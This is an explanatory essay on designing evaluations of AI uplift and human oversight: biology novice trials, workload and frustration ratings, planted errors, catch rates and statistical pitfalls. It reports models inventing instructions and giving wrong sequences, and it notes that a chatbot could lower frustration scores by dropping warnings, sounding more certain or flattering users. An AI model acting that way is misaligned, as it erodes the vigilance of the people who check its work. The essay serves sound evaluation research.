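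There are hints both that high performance ratings meant success and that they meant failure. In the first days, AI users typically passed the pipetting task after two days and five attempts, while the others needed three days and eight attempts. People who were doing better would probably feel that they were, which suggests that high ratings meant success. But performance ratings fell in both groups along with effort and frustration, as they should when work gets easier if high ratings mean failure, as on NASA's version of the scale. Ratings could also have fallen on a reversed scale, where high ratings mean success, because participants moved on to harder tasks and failed more often.

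The direction of the performance scale determines which group had the higher workload in week 1. Assuming a scale from 0 to 10, NASA's version gives a raw score of 4.8 with AI and 4.7 without. If high ratings meant success instead, the performance ratings have to be flipped before averaging, and the scores become 4.5 with AI and 4.7 without.

The original questionnaire would show which version of the performance scale was used. If it isn't available, the individual ratings should help. People who feel unsuccessful tend to be frustrated, so performance and frustration ratings should rise together on NASA's version, where a higher score means worse performance, and move in opposite directions on the other.

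### Do equal ratings point to the limits of the AI?

Between week 2 and week 8, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Hong and colleagues argue that the AI's limitations, not the general difficulty of the tasks, must have caused the AI users' disappointment, since both groups gave similar workload ratings for frustration, effort and performance.

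This doesn't necessarily follow, because difficult tasks could easily change the two groups' opinions of AI in opposite directions. People who are stuck without AI can imagine that it would have solved the problem, while people who are stuck with it know that it hasn't. Hard tasks could therefore produce the opinions that the researchers found, along with equal frustration in both groups. Disappointing AI could produce the same pattern, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

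By week 8, the two groups were probably also rating different mixtures of tasks. Participants chose which tasks to do and rated only those. Some tasks opened later than others, and nobody could start virus production before succeeding at cell culture, which more of the AI users did.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone in week 8 is either growing cells or producing virus. People without AI rate their frustration at 4 for growing cells and 6 for producing virus, and AI lowers both ratings by half a point. Growing cells accounts for 70% of the ratings in the internet group but only 45% in the AI group, because more people there have moved on to producing virus.

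- Internet only: 0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 6 = 4.6
- With AI: 0.45 × 3.5 + 0.55 × 5.5 = 4.6

The averages are equal even though AI made both tasks less frustrating. The bias can also go the other way, because someone who abandons the most frustrating task stops rating it.

Comparing ratings separately for each task would only partly solve the problem, since the people who reach virus production with AI may be less skilled than those who get there without it. Week 1 comes closest to a fair comparison, because everyone had to start with pipetting. Average frustration and effort that week were the same in both groups, to one decimal place.

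The researchers are probably right that the AI had limits, but the evidence for this comes from the chat logs. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for DNA assembly. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

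Those hasty requests may not count as overreliance. Hong and colleagues suspect that many novices lacked the knowledge to spot the mistakes. Frustration wouldn't reveal such errors at first, because a novice who trusts a wrong list of materials has no reason to be frustrated until the experiment fails.

### Better answers and more frustrated comments

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, which found much more uplift. The 57 participants worked at a computer on eight sets of difficult biology problems, the longest of which had a 13-hour limit. Ten people without a scientific background answered many written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each and were randomly assigned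 to have access to AI or not.

AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper also describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a very large gain. The result may differ from the laboratory trial's partly because these tasks needed no manual skill.

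After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone. Language models then labelled these texts using a list of codes, including five for feelings. Zhang and colleagues estimate how much AI changed the share of *responses* with each code, adjusting for differences between people and questions. They also report the share of *participants* who received each code at least once.

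| Code | Estimated change with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Participants without AI | Participants with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | +38.6 (10.0 to 64.6) | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Confidence | +33.3 (11.8 to 51.5) | 52.9% | 57.1% |
| Gratitude | +45.0 (4.2 to 78.6) | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Overwhelm | +39.5 (4.9 to 71.6) | 20.6% | 10.4% |
| Confusion | +12.3 (−6.1 to 30.3) | 91.2% | 70.1% |

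If the results are taken at face value, AI made people right more often, and also more confident, more grateful and more frustrated. An evaluator would therefore have been wrong to treat frustration as a sign that the tool was useless.

### How solid is the rise in frustration?

The estimate of 38.6 points is imprecise. The true increase could be as small as 10 points or as large as 65.

It is also much larger than the simple difference between participants, which is nine points. For overwhelm and confusion, the two methods give differences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to use the participant figures to compare the groups, and the methods do measure different things. A few people who wrote many responses can dominate a count of responses but hardly affect a count of participants. Still, the paper should explain more fully why the direction changes with the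 method of counting.

The table of participant figures is supposed to cover 57 people, but its percentages fit groups of 77 with AI and 68 without, possibly because it counts people once for each problem set they worked on. The statistical analysis kept only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, but the study's design lists only one or two people per question for most problem sets. "Question" may mean something different in the two places, so it is hard to tell which responses the 38.6 points come from.

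A more basic problem is that the researchers asked the two groups different questions. They asked AI users to describe instances where the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", and asked the other group about their biggest roadblocks and whether an LLM might have helped. An AI user who answers politely and in full will probably write something that counts as frustration, even if the annoyance lasted ten seconds.

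AI users also wrote more, averaging 92 words per response against 41, and a longer response is more likely to mention any given feeling. If each stretch of 41 words had a 20% chance of containing a frustrated remark, a 92-word response would have a 39% chance. The share of frustrated responses would nearly double even if AI users were no more frustrated.

Zhang and colleagues think that AI users' responses often contained passages written by a model. If so, the codes for confidence and gratitude may partly describe the model's style rather than the participants' own.

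The appendix lists all the codes with definitions and examples. Frustration means voicing irritation or annoyance, and "challenging but okay" doesn't count. But the paper doesn't compare the AI annotators with human coders, so readers can't tell how often the annotators were right or whether they were equally accurate for both groups. The responses given to the annotators weren't labeled by group, but their content could often have revealed it, since only AI users had reason to complain about a model's answers.

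Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that AI doesn't necessarily make tasks feel easier, but their own difficulty ratings suggest that it did. People without AI mostly rated the tasks between 8 and 10 for difficulty, while people with AI gave clearly lower ratings. The conclusion and the ratings are compatible if people found the problems easier but the tool annoying. For example, a long answer that is hard to follow may irritate someone even if they would have had no answer without AI.

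Differences in the questions could also explain why the two trials seem to disagree. Active Site's participants used the NASA-TLX to rate how frustrated they felt during a task, whatever the cause, whereas the Scale AI questions gave participants a chance to complain about the AI in particular. Only the first kind of question allows a fair comparison between groups, but complaints about the AI are more useful for finding out what to fix.

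### More confidence, and more confident mistakes

Participants also gave a confidence score from 1 to 100 every half hour, along with their best answer so far. Because these scores don't depend on the AI annotators, they are the better evidence about confidence. Participants with AI were more confident throughout, on every set of problems.

Higher confidence didn't always come with better work. On the long virology task, people with AI were more confident but averaged 53%, compared with 58% for people without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably left the AI with less to add.

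Both the group with AI and the group without it were overconfident. People who were 100% confident scored about 45% with AI and 35% without. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI users were better calibrated, which is true at any given confidence level above 40%.

But AI users also chose the highest confidence levels far more often, so they may have made more confident mistakes in total. As an invented example, suppose people without AI are fully confident in 20 of 100 answers and people with AI in 50. At the accuracy rates above, the first group would give 13 fully confident wrong answers and the AI group about 27. AI could therefore improve calibration and still double the number of fully confident errors, which people are unlikely to check.

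### Why following the model paid off

On several problem sets, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On another set, LAB-Bench, the figures were 60% and 42%. The comparison is a little unfair because novices could not know in advance which model would do best, and about half of the AI users expressed doubt about which model to believe. But it suggests that people often rejected good answers or never got them.

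Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better. This is to be expected when the model knows far more than the person. Overruling the model raises a person's score only if they are right more often than the model would have been on the questions where they overrule it. Novices without AI scored about 5% on a test of virology troubleshooting. A novice whose own answers would be right only 5% of the time should keep the model's answer unless it has less than a 5% chance of being right.

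Deference may not have caused all of the better scores, because people probably defer more when several models agree, and models tend to agree on questions that are easy for them. On one test, though, novices with AI did better than they would have by copying the best model. They scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

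Paul would do well on most of these tests, since he accepts what the model gives him. The same habit is riskier in his own job, because anyone can look up a figure in an inspection report. Ines can correctly overrule the model without any expertise if she finds the right page. The value of deference depends on whether the person can tell when the model is wrong, and a novice facing a virology question mostly can't.

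83% of AI users described verifying a model's output at least once, but only 17% described correcting a major error. They may have checked badly, found little to correct, or not written about their corrections. Most also had no financial reason to check carefully, because they were answering written questions for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers.

The researchers may be able to learn more without a new trial, because their platform logged nearly all the queries and the problems had known answers. They could count how often a model gave each participant a wrong answer and how often the participant submitted it anyway. This would be a rougher measure than the share of planted errors that participants catch, because people saw different mistakes, but it would show whether the confident participants were also the ones who accepted the wrong answers.

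### The red button that wasn't there

The Los Alamos pilot had only five people in each group, but its researchers watched them closely enough to see what confused them. The task was to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common three-day exercise.

On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A final laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show how far novices would get alone or how frustrated they would be.

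In an earlier version of the set-up, volunteers talked to ChatGPT and showed it their workspace through a camera. ChatGPT repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that invented details like this caused substantial confusion. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to a text-based reasoning model.

The volunteers' confusion was a good sign, or at least better than no confusion, because it came from seeing that the machine in front of them didn't match the instructions. A wrong DNA sequence looks much like a right one, so the novices in the larger trial could request the wrong materials without feeling confused. Evaluators who count moments of confusion to find an AI's mistakes will mostly find the ones people can notice for themselves, and miss those that are more likely to go uncorrected.

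Some volunteers at Los Alamos also disliked the AI's voice, found that it interrupted them with too many questions, or struggled to point the camera at their work. These problems are unrelated to accuracy, but they could raise a frustration rating as much as a wrong instruction would.

That is a practical reason for the researchers' advice to document what people do with the AI rather than guess what they think or feel. They suggest having several observers take notes independently and recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage. For the red button, an observer could write that the volunteer searched the front of the machine, asked the model again, got the same answer and went to look for a manual. It would be shorter to write that the volunteer was confused, but another observer might have interpreted the same behavior as careful.

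The advice concerns observers' guesses, such as "seems frustrated", so it doesn't rule out asking people how they feel. If a volunteer rates their own frustration at 70, an evaluator who also has a record of what happened could find out whether the frustration came from the missing button or from the voice.

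## Adding process measures to a safety evaluation

The biology trials recorded how people felt or behaved, but not how many planted mistakes they caught. An evaluator who wants both kinds of evidence has to plan for them before the trial starts. The plan depends on whether the evaluation is about novices who might do something dangerous with AI or overseers who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

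| Step | Novices: what could they do with AI? | Overseers: do they notice its mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | Does the model need stronger safeguards? | Can these people approve the AI's work? |
| 2. Choose comparison groups | People with AI, people with ordinary tools, AI alone | People using different versions of the checking system, AI alone |
| 3. Fix the measures | Steps completed, mistakes at each step | Catch rate, correct outputs rejected |
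| 4. Plant harmless errors | In a separate group or a separate task | At known points throughout the work |
| 5. Rate workload | After each task, in every group | After each batch of outputs |
| 6. Log checking | Sources opened, questions asked | Sources opened before each approval |
| 7. Test later without AI | Shows what they learned | Shows whether they can still judge the work themselves |
| 8. Analyse and report | By assigned group, with both success rates | By assigned group, with the range for the catch rate |

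### Start with the decision

For overseers, the evaluator can work out how high the catch rate has to be from the number of errors the organisation can tolerate. Suppose Ines's office expects 1,000 AI drafts a year, 50 of them with an error, and can live with ten wrong summaries reaching clients. Its checkers then have to catch at least 80% of the errors. If they catch 90 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, which is good enough. If they catch 85, it could be as low as 77%. (Both ranges would be wider if only a few people did the checking.)

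Checkers could also catch every error by rejecting every draft, so the office needs a limit on how many correct drafts they reject.

For novices, the decision is usually whether to release a model or add safeguards. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise starting with an explicit description of the attacker, including skills, motives and resources, because this determines what counts as uplift. The evaluator should then specify which results would change the decision. Workload shouldn't be one of them, because a novice can find a dangerous task exhausting and still complete it.

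### Choose the comparison groups

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure *harmful capability uplift*, the ability to cause harm that a model gives people beyond what conventional tools give them. They recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

Their main measure is a ratio:

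Uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

The ratio is easy to understand, but a rise from 1% to 5% gives the same ratio as a rise from 15% to 75%. The ratio is also infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible, but in a small trial it could easily be luck. If 5% of novices can do a task unaided, more than a third of groups of 20 will have no successes, and a single success with AI would then make the ratio infinite. Reporting both success rates next to the ratio is safer.

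The most useful comparison for overseers is often between ways of presenting the AI's work, such as drafts with and without page links. To test whether people check an AI less than they would check a colleague, an evaluator could give everyone the same drafts, with the same errors, but put a colleague's name on the copies that half of them receive.

It can be difficult to keep the unaided group away from AI, which many search engines now include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with people who had run uplift studies, warns that participants may use AI at home after a session. It suggests putting monitoring tools on the study's devices and reporting any breaches.

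### Fix the measures in advance

Under one of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers list the ways an AI tool might fail and how they would detect each. Reduced effort is one of the example failures, but reduced cognitive load is also one of the examples of how AI might help.

A lower NASA-TLX score is consistent with both help and failure, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand which other results would distinguish them. Ines's office could treat lower workload as a benefit if checkers still catch 80% of errors, and as a sign of possible complacency if they catch fewer and, according to the log, opened the inspection report less often.

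The choice of workload scales can affect the result, so it is also best made in advance. Yu and colleagues compared the workload people predicted for tasks with AI to the workload they then reported. The overall averages did not differ significantly, but on three of the five questions, including mental demand, people had predicted significantly less than they reported.

It is best to ask participants some questions, such as how carefully they usually check, before they get the AI, since using it might change their answers. But asking first may make them think about checking. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off, and one design it considers randomly assigns participants to answer before or after the treatment. An evaluator could randomise the timing of questions about checking in the same way, then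 see whether the people who answered first caught more errors.

### Plant errors without spoiling the uplift estimate

Planting errors in a novice trial changes the success rate the trial is supposed to measure. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a procedure unaided and 20% can with AI. If the evaluator plants one error that ruins the result unless the novice catches it, and 40% catch it, the success rate with AI falls to 8%. The model then appears to slightly reduce novices' chances of success, although it doubles them when no error is planted.

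To avoid this, the evaluator can use the unmodified model in the main comparison and give the doctored version to a third group. A cheaper option is to add a short task with planted errors after collecting the main results, so that discovering the errors can't make participants suspicious during the part that measures uplift.

An overseer trial tests whether people catch planted errors, so the errors belong in the main task. They should resemble the AI's real errors in type and difficulty, and they should be harmless even if everyone misses them. A wrong figure in a practice report is suitable, but a wrong safety instruction for a machine someone is about to use is not. Because the trial deceives participants, it needs ethics board approval, and the evaluator should tell participants about the errors afterwards.

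Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest planting obstacles in the work, such as incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. Both groups then face the same obstacles. But they recommend choosing problems that might be hard to diagnose without AI, so the design itself creates some of the uplift. Their advice to split the procedure into separate segments is more useful here. If people can attempt each segment even after failing the one before, the evaluator can count mistakes at every stage, including late stages that few novices would otherwise reach.

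### Collect ratings and logs

Participants can rate their workload right after each task, before they learn how well they did. The software should log when they open a source, ask the AI a question and accept its answer. The order of these events matters most, because a participant who opens a source only after accepting the answer did not use it to check the answer first.

Apart from the AI, both groups should use the same software. Otherwise, frustration with a slow login page or a badly placed button in one version will look like frustration with the AI. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing any custom interface thoroughly for such problems. The 2026 guidelines also call for matching cognitive load between the two interfaces. That makes sense for menus and layout, but matching the load of the whole task would remove the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

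### Test people again without AI

A later test without AI shows whether overseers have kept the skill to judge the AI's work. It also shows whether novices have learned the procedure. Those who have could repeat it after losing access to the model, so safeguards added later would be less effective.

The evaluator needs to keep the unaided group away from AI until this later test is over. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should consider offering that group access to the AI after the study, to be fair to them. Giving them access before the later test would ruin the comparison.

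### What an oversight test can show

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested overseers on a task close to real oversight work. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers had answers from high-quality raters for all 1,918 sentences, so they could count missed errors without planting any.

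A second AI, which searched the web for evidence, judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people were right on 75.1%, and the majority view of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority view was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off partly because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

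Search results and quoted evidence from the AI raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that people got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. When the AI also showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much, although a ready-made verdict probably takes less effort to use.

As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading displays made them less accurate. An organisation that tests its overseers only in their first week could choose a display that later does harm. It should repeat the test once they have experience, using the kinds of cases they will receive.

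### Four people with the same AI

An invented example shows what workload and frustration ratings add once the evaluator knows how much people gained from AI and how many errors they caught. Ines, Paul, Mara and another colleague, Tomas, all write summaries with and without AI. The evaluator measures their gain in correct summaries per day on ordinary drafts, then gives each person ten drafts with a planted error. The last two columns of numbers compare each person's workload and frustration with and without AI, rated from 0 to 100.

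| | Task gain | Errors caught | Workload | Frustration | What the ratings suggest | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | +50% | 8 of 10 | −40 | +20 | The AI relieved her of work other than checking | Whether the checking or the tool annoys her |
| Paul | +60% | 1 of 10 | −40 | −30 | He may not be trying to check | Whether he could find the errors if he tried |
| Mara | 0% | 9 of 10 | +10 | +20 | Checking may use up the time the AI saves | Whether she checks more than the risk warrants |
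| Tomas | 0% | 1 of 10 | −30 | 0 | He may have used the AI to take it easier | Whether a better tool would help him |

The ratings don't change the main verdict on any of them. Paul shouldn't approve the AI's work unsupervised, whatever he says about his workload, and Ines's frustration is no reason to take the tool away from her.

The ratings are more useful for deciding what to do next. If Paul's workload had gone up by ten points instead, he would more likely be looking for errors and missing them. Training or page links might then help him more than a reminder to check. If Mara's workload had stayed the same, she might be ignoring the drafts and writing everything herself, which would be underreliance. A log of how much of each draft she kept would show whether she was.

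Ten errors per person is also too few to judge individuals with confidence. Ines caught eight out of ten, which is compatible with a true catch rate from 44% to 97%.

### Why comparing only frustrated users misleads

An evaluator might want to know whether AI helps people who are struggling, and so compare only the participants who reported high frustration. This can make a helpful AI look harmful. Suppose each group in a trial is half quick learners and half slow learners:

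| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Frustrated without AI | Frustrated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learners | 60% | 70% | All | None |
| Slow learners | 20% | 30% | All | All |

AI raises everyone's chance of success by ten points, so the overall rate goes from 40% to 50%. But the frustrated people without AI include both quick and slow learners, and 40% of them succeed. The frustrated people with AI are all slow learners, and only 30% of them succeed. Among frustrated people, AI therefore seems to lower success by ten points, because it ended the frustration of the quick learners, who were the most likely to succeed.

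The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a medical version of the problem. If a treatment keeps more weak patients alive than the alternative, the treated survivors will include more weak patients, so comparing only survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is.

Adjusting statistically for workload causes a different problem. Suppose AI raises people's scores by 12 points, eight of them because the work is less tiring. Comparing people with equal workloads would remove those eight points and make the AI's effect look like only four, although the AI caused all 12. Another textbook, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), calls adjusting for things measured after treatment "almost always a bad idea."

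Even the remaining four points may be wrong. *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) points out that a similar experiment randomized who got the treatment, but not what happened between treatment and outcome. Skilled people may both find the work easier and do it better. To learn whether lower workload itself improves results, the evaluator would have to vary workload at random, for example by giving some people a clearer layout.

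The same problem affects several common analyses:

- **Time:** The 2026 guidelines tell researchers to report results with and without adjusting for time spent. AI changes how long people take, so the adjusted result can't be read as the AI's effect.
- **Amount of use:** Hong and colleagues found that heavier AI users in the Active Site trial did no better. But people who were stuck may have asked the AI more questions, which would hide a benefit.
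- **Exclusions:** Removing people who seemed careless during the trial can remove exactly those whom the AI made complacent. Attention checks should come before anyone learns their group.

The main analysis should be *intention-to-treat*, which means comparing participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the AI. It can also compare average frustration between those groups, because frustration is then an outcome and isn't used to select participants. It can adjust for ratings of a reference task done before the trial.

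### How many people, and what to report

The recent proposals differ on how much evidence is enough. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, at the usual 5% significance level. The 2026 guidelines set a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because false positives could mislead a young field.

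The two approaches need trials of nearly the same size. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 160 people per group under Vaccaro and colleagues' standard and, with the conventional 80% chance of detection, about 170 under the stricter threshold. The approaches differ in how they treat a result of *p* = 0.03. For a decision about dangerous capabilities, treating that result as a reason for caution and a bigger trial seems wiser than dismissing it.

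Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal significance tests make sense for uplift because people and circumstances vary so much, so they prefer detailed description. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that it can reveal successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up isn't the same as the chance of success. Even if 1% of people would succeed, a group of 100 would include no successes 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require about 300 people.

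Descriptive analysis is a good way to find where people go wrong, and ten participants can be enough to reveal a confusing instruction. But it can't establish that an AI gives little uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using an equivalence test for that, which tests whether any effect falls within limits chosen beforehand.

The final report should include the catch rate and its range, the number of correct outputs people rejected, the scores on each workload scale by group, the exact wording and direction of the scales, and how many people skipped the ratings.

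### What current guidance covers

Early guidance mostly just argued that safety evaluations should study people. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 safety evaluations involving people. In most, people only read a model's output or chatted with the model, and few worked on a task with its help. The paper proposed *human interaction evaluations*, which examine how people use a model, what results they get, or both.

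Their example for overreliance has hiring managers assess job candidates with or without a chatbot. It records the time between questions, the number of follow-up questions after a recommendation, and how far the model's score moved the manager's decision, separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Managers also rate the model's accuracy, fairness and reliability, and how much they regret their decisions. Regret is a form of affect, but managers don't rate their workload. Ibrahim and other colleagues have since argued that measuring overreliance should be central to work on language models.

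The 2026 guidelines cover behaviour thoroughly. They list complacency, overreliance and loss of skill among the harms that researchers should define in advance and report for both groups. They also recommend activity logs, interviews, recordings of people thinking aloud and "perception measures", but none of the 33 guidelines names a workload questionnaire.

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers what developers disclose when they publish chemical and biological test results. Its first version has 28 criteria, including whether a developer stated which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. This version focuses on automated tests and gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies, in an appendix. Many of the experts interviewed for that appendix said participants often use AI less than researchers expect. Some had seen people use it too much and forget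 they could also search the internet.

One of STREAM's sample texts shows how observations could affect a release decision. In it, an imaginary safety team member is more worried by what observers saw during an uplift task than by the measured uplift, and argues for a higher risk rating.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers collect workload or frustration ratings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded recent model reports against the STREAM standard, but left out trials with people because STREAM doesn't cover them. Vaccaro and colleagues examined uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticised their small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods, which are more basic problems than a missing questionnaire. Los Alamos, a government laboratory, reported its volunteers' confusion and annoyance as observations,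 without a rating scale.

### Cost and timing

According to METR (2026), a rigorous trial with people can take many weeks, while AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the biology trial that METR describes. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release.

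Researchers have proposed several ways around this. Romero-Severson and colleagues would run one or a few large trials, find out where AI helps, and turn those points into automated tests for later models. Vaccaro and colleagues would use past trial results to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes shared libraries of standard tasks, so that each team wouldn't have to design its own.

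The forecasts will be weak at first, because estimating the influence of several benchmarks takes results from many trials, which the field lacks. They would also predict uplift better than they would predict vigilance. Benchmark scores describe the model, but the rate at which people catch its errors also depends on how they respond to it, and they could check a more accurate model less.

Cost is a better argument against running a trial than against adding process measures to one. Workload ratings take up very little of a four-hour laboratory session. Planting errors takes more work, since someone has to write them, test whether people can detect them and possibly recruit a third group. Overseer trials are much cheaper than laboratory ones, because people can do them at a desk in an afternoon.

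METR's advice for companies that can't wait for results is to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

### Measuring people changes what they do

People can check more when they are watched or asked about their checking, so a trial may overstate how often they catch errors. This is dangerous when deciding about oversight because it makes human checking look more reliable than it is.

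The evaluator can estimate part of this effect by leaving the checking questions out for a random quarter of participants and comparing their catch rate with everyone else's. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of simply being in a trial. To estimate that, an organisation could tell overseers that it occasionally plants errors in their normal work, then do so and remove any they miss before the work goes out. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

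### Privacy

Logs of everything people type and open can contain medical questions, private messages or, in a biology trial, dangerous information. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should tell participants about the logging and let them consent separately to different uses of their data.

Evaluators can also collect less data. To tell whether Paul checked a figure, they need to know whether he opened page 23 before approving the draft, not what else was on his screen. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep the plans for sensitive studies in a restricted registry, where independent reviewers could see them before the trial starts.

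Employers could also use a low catch rate to discipline overseers. Overseers who expect this may reject anything doubtful to protect themselves, and the test will then no longer measure how they normally work. Reporting only group results reduces the pressure but makes it harder to help someone like Paul.

### Making the frustration score look good

If safety reports included frustration scores, developers would have a reason to lower them, and some of the easiest ways would make people less watchful. A chatbot could leave out warnings, sound more certain or praise the user's work. It could also show a verdict instead of the evidence, the kind of change that led to overreliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

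Evaluators could set no target for frustration and publish frustration scores only alongside the catch rate, the share of planted errors that users catch, using errors the developer hasn't seen. A developer that reduces frustration without lowering the catch rate has made a real improvement. Page links, for example, might make checking less tedious and more common.

Low frustration isn't desirable in a trial of dangerous tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. If that safeguard worked, novices in the AI group would probably finish fewer steps and complain more.
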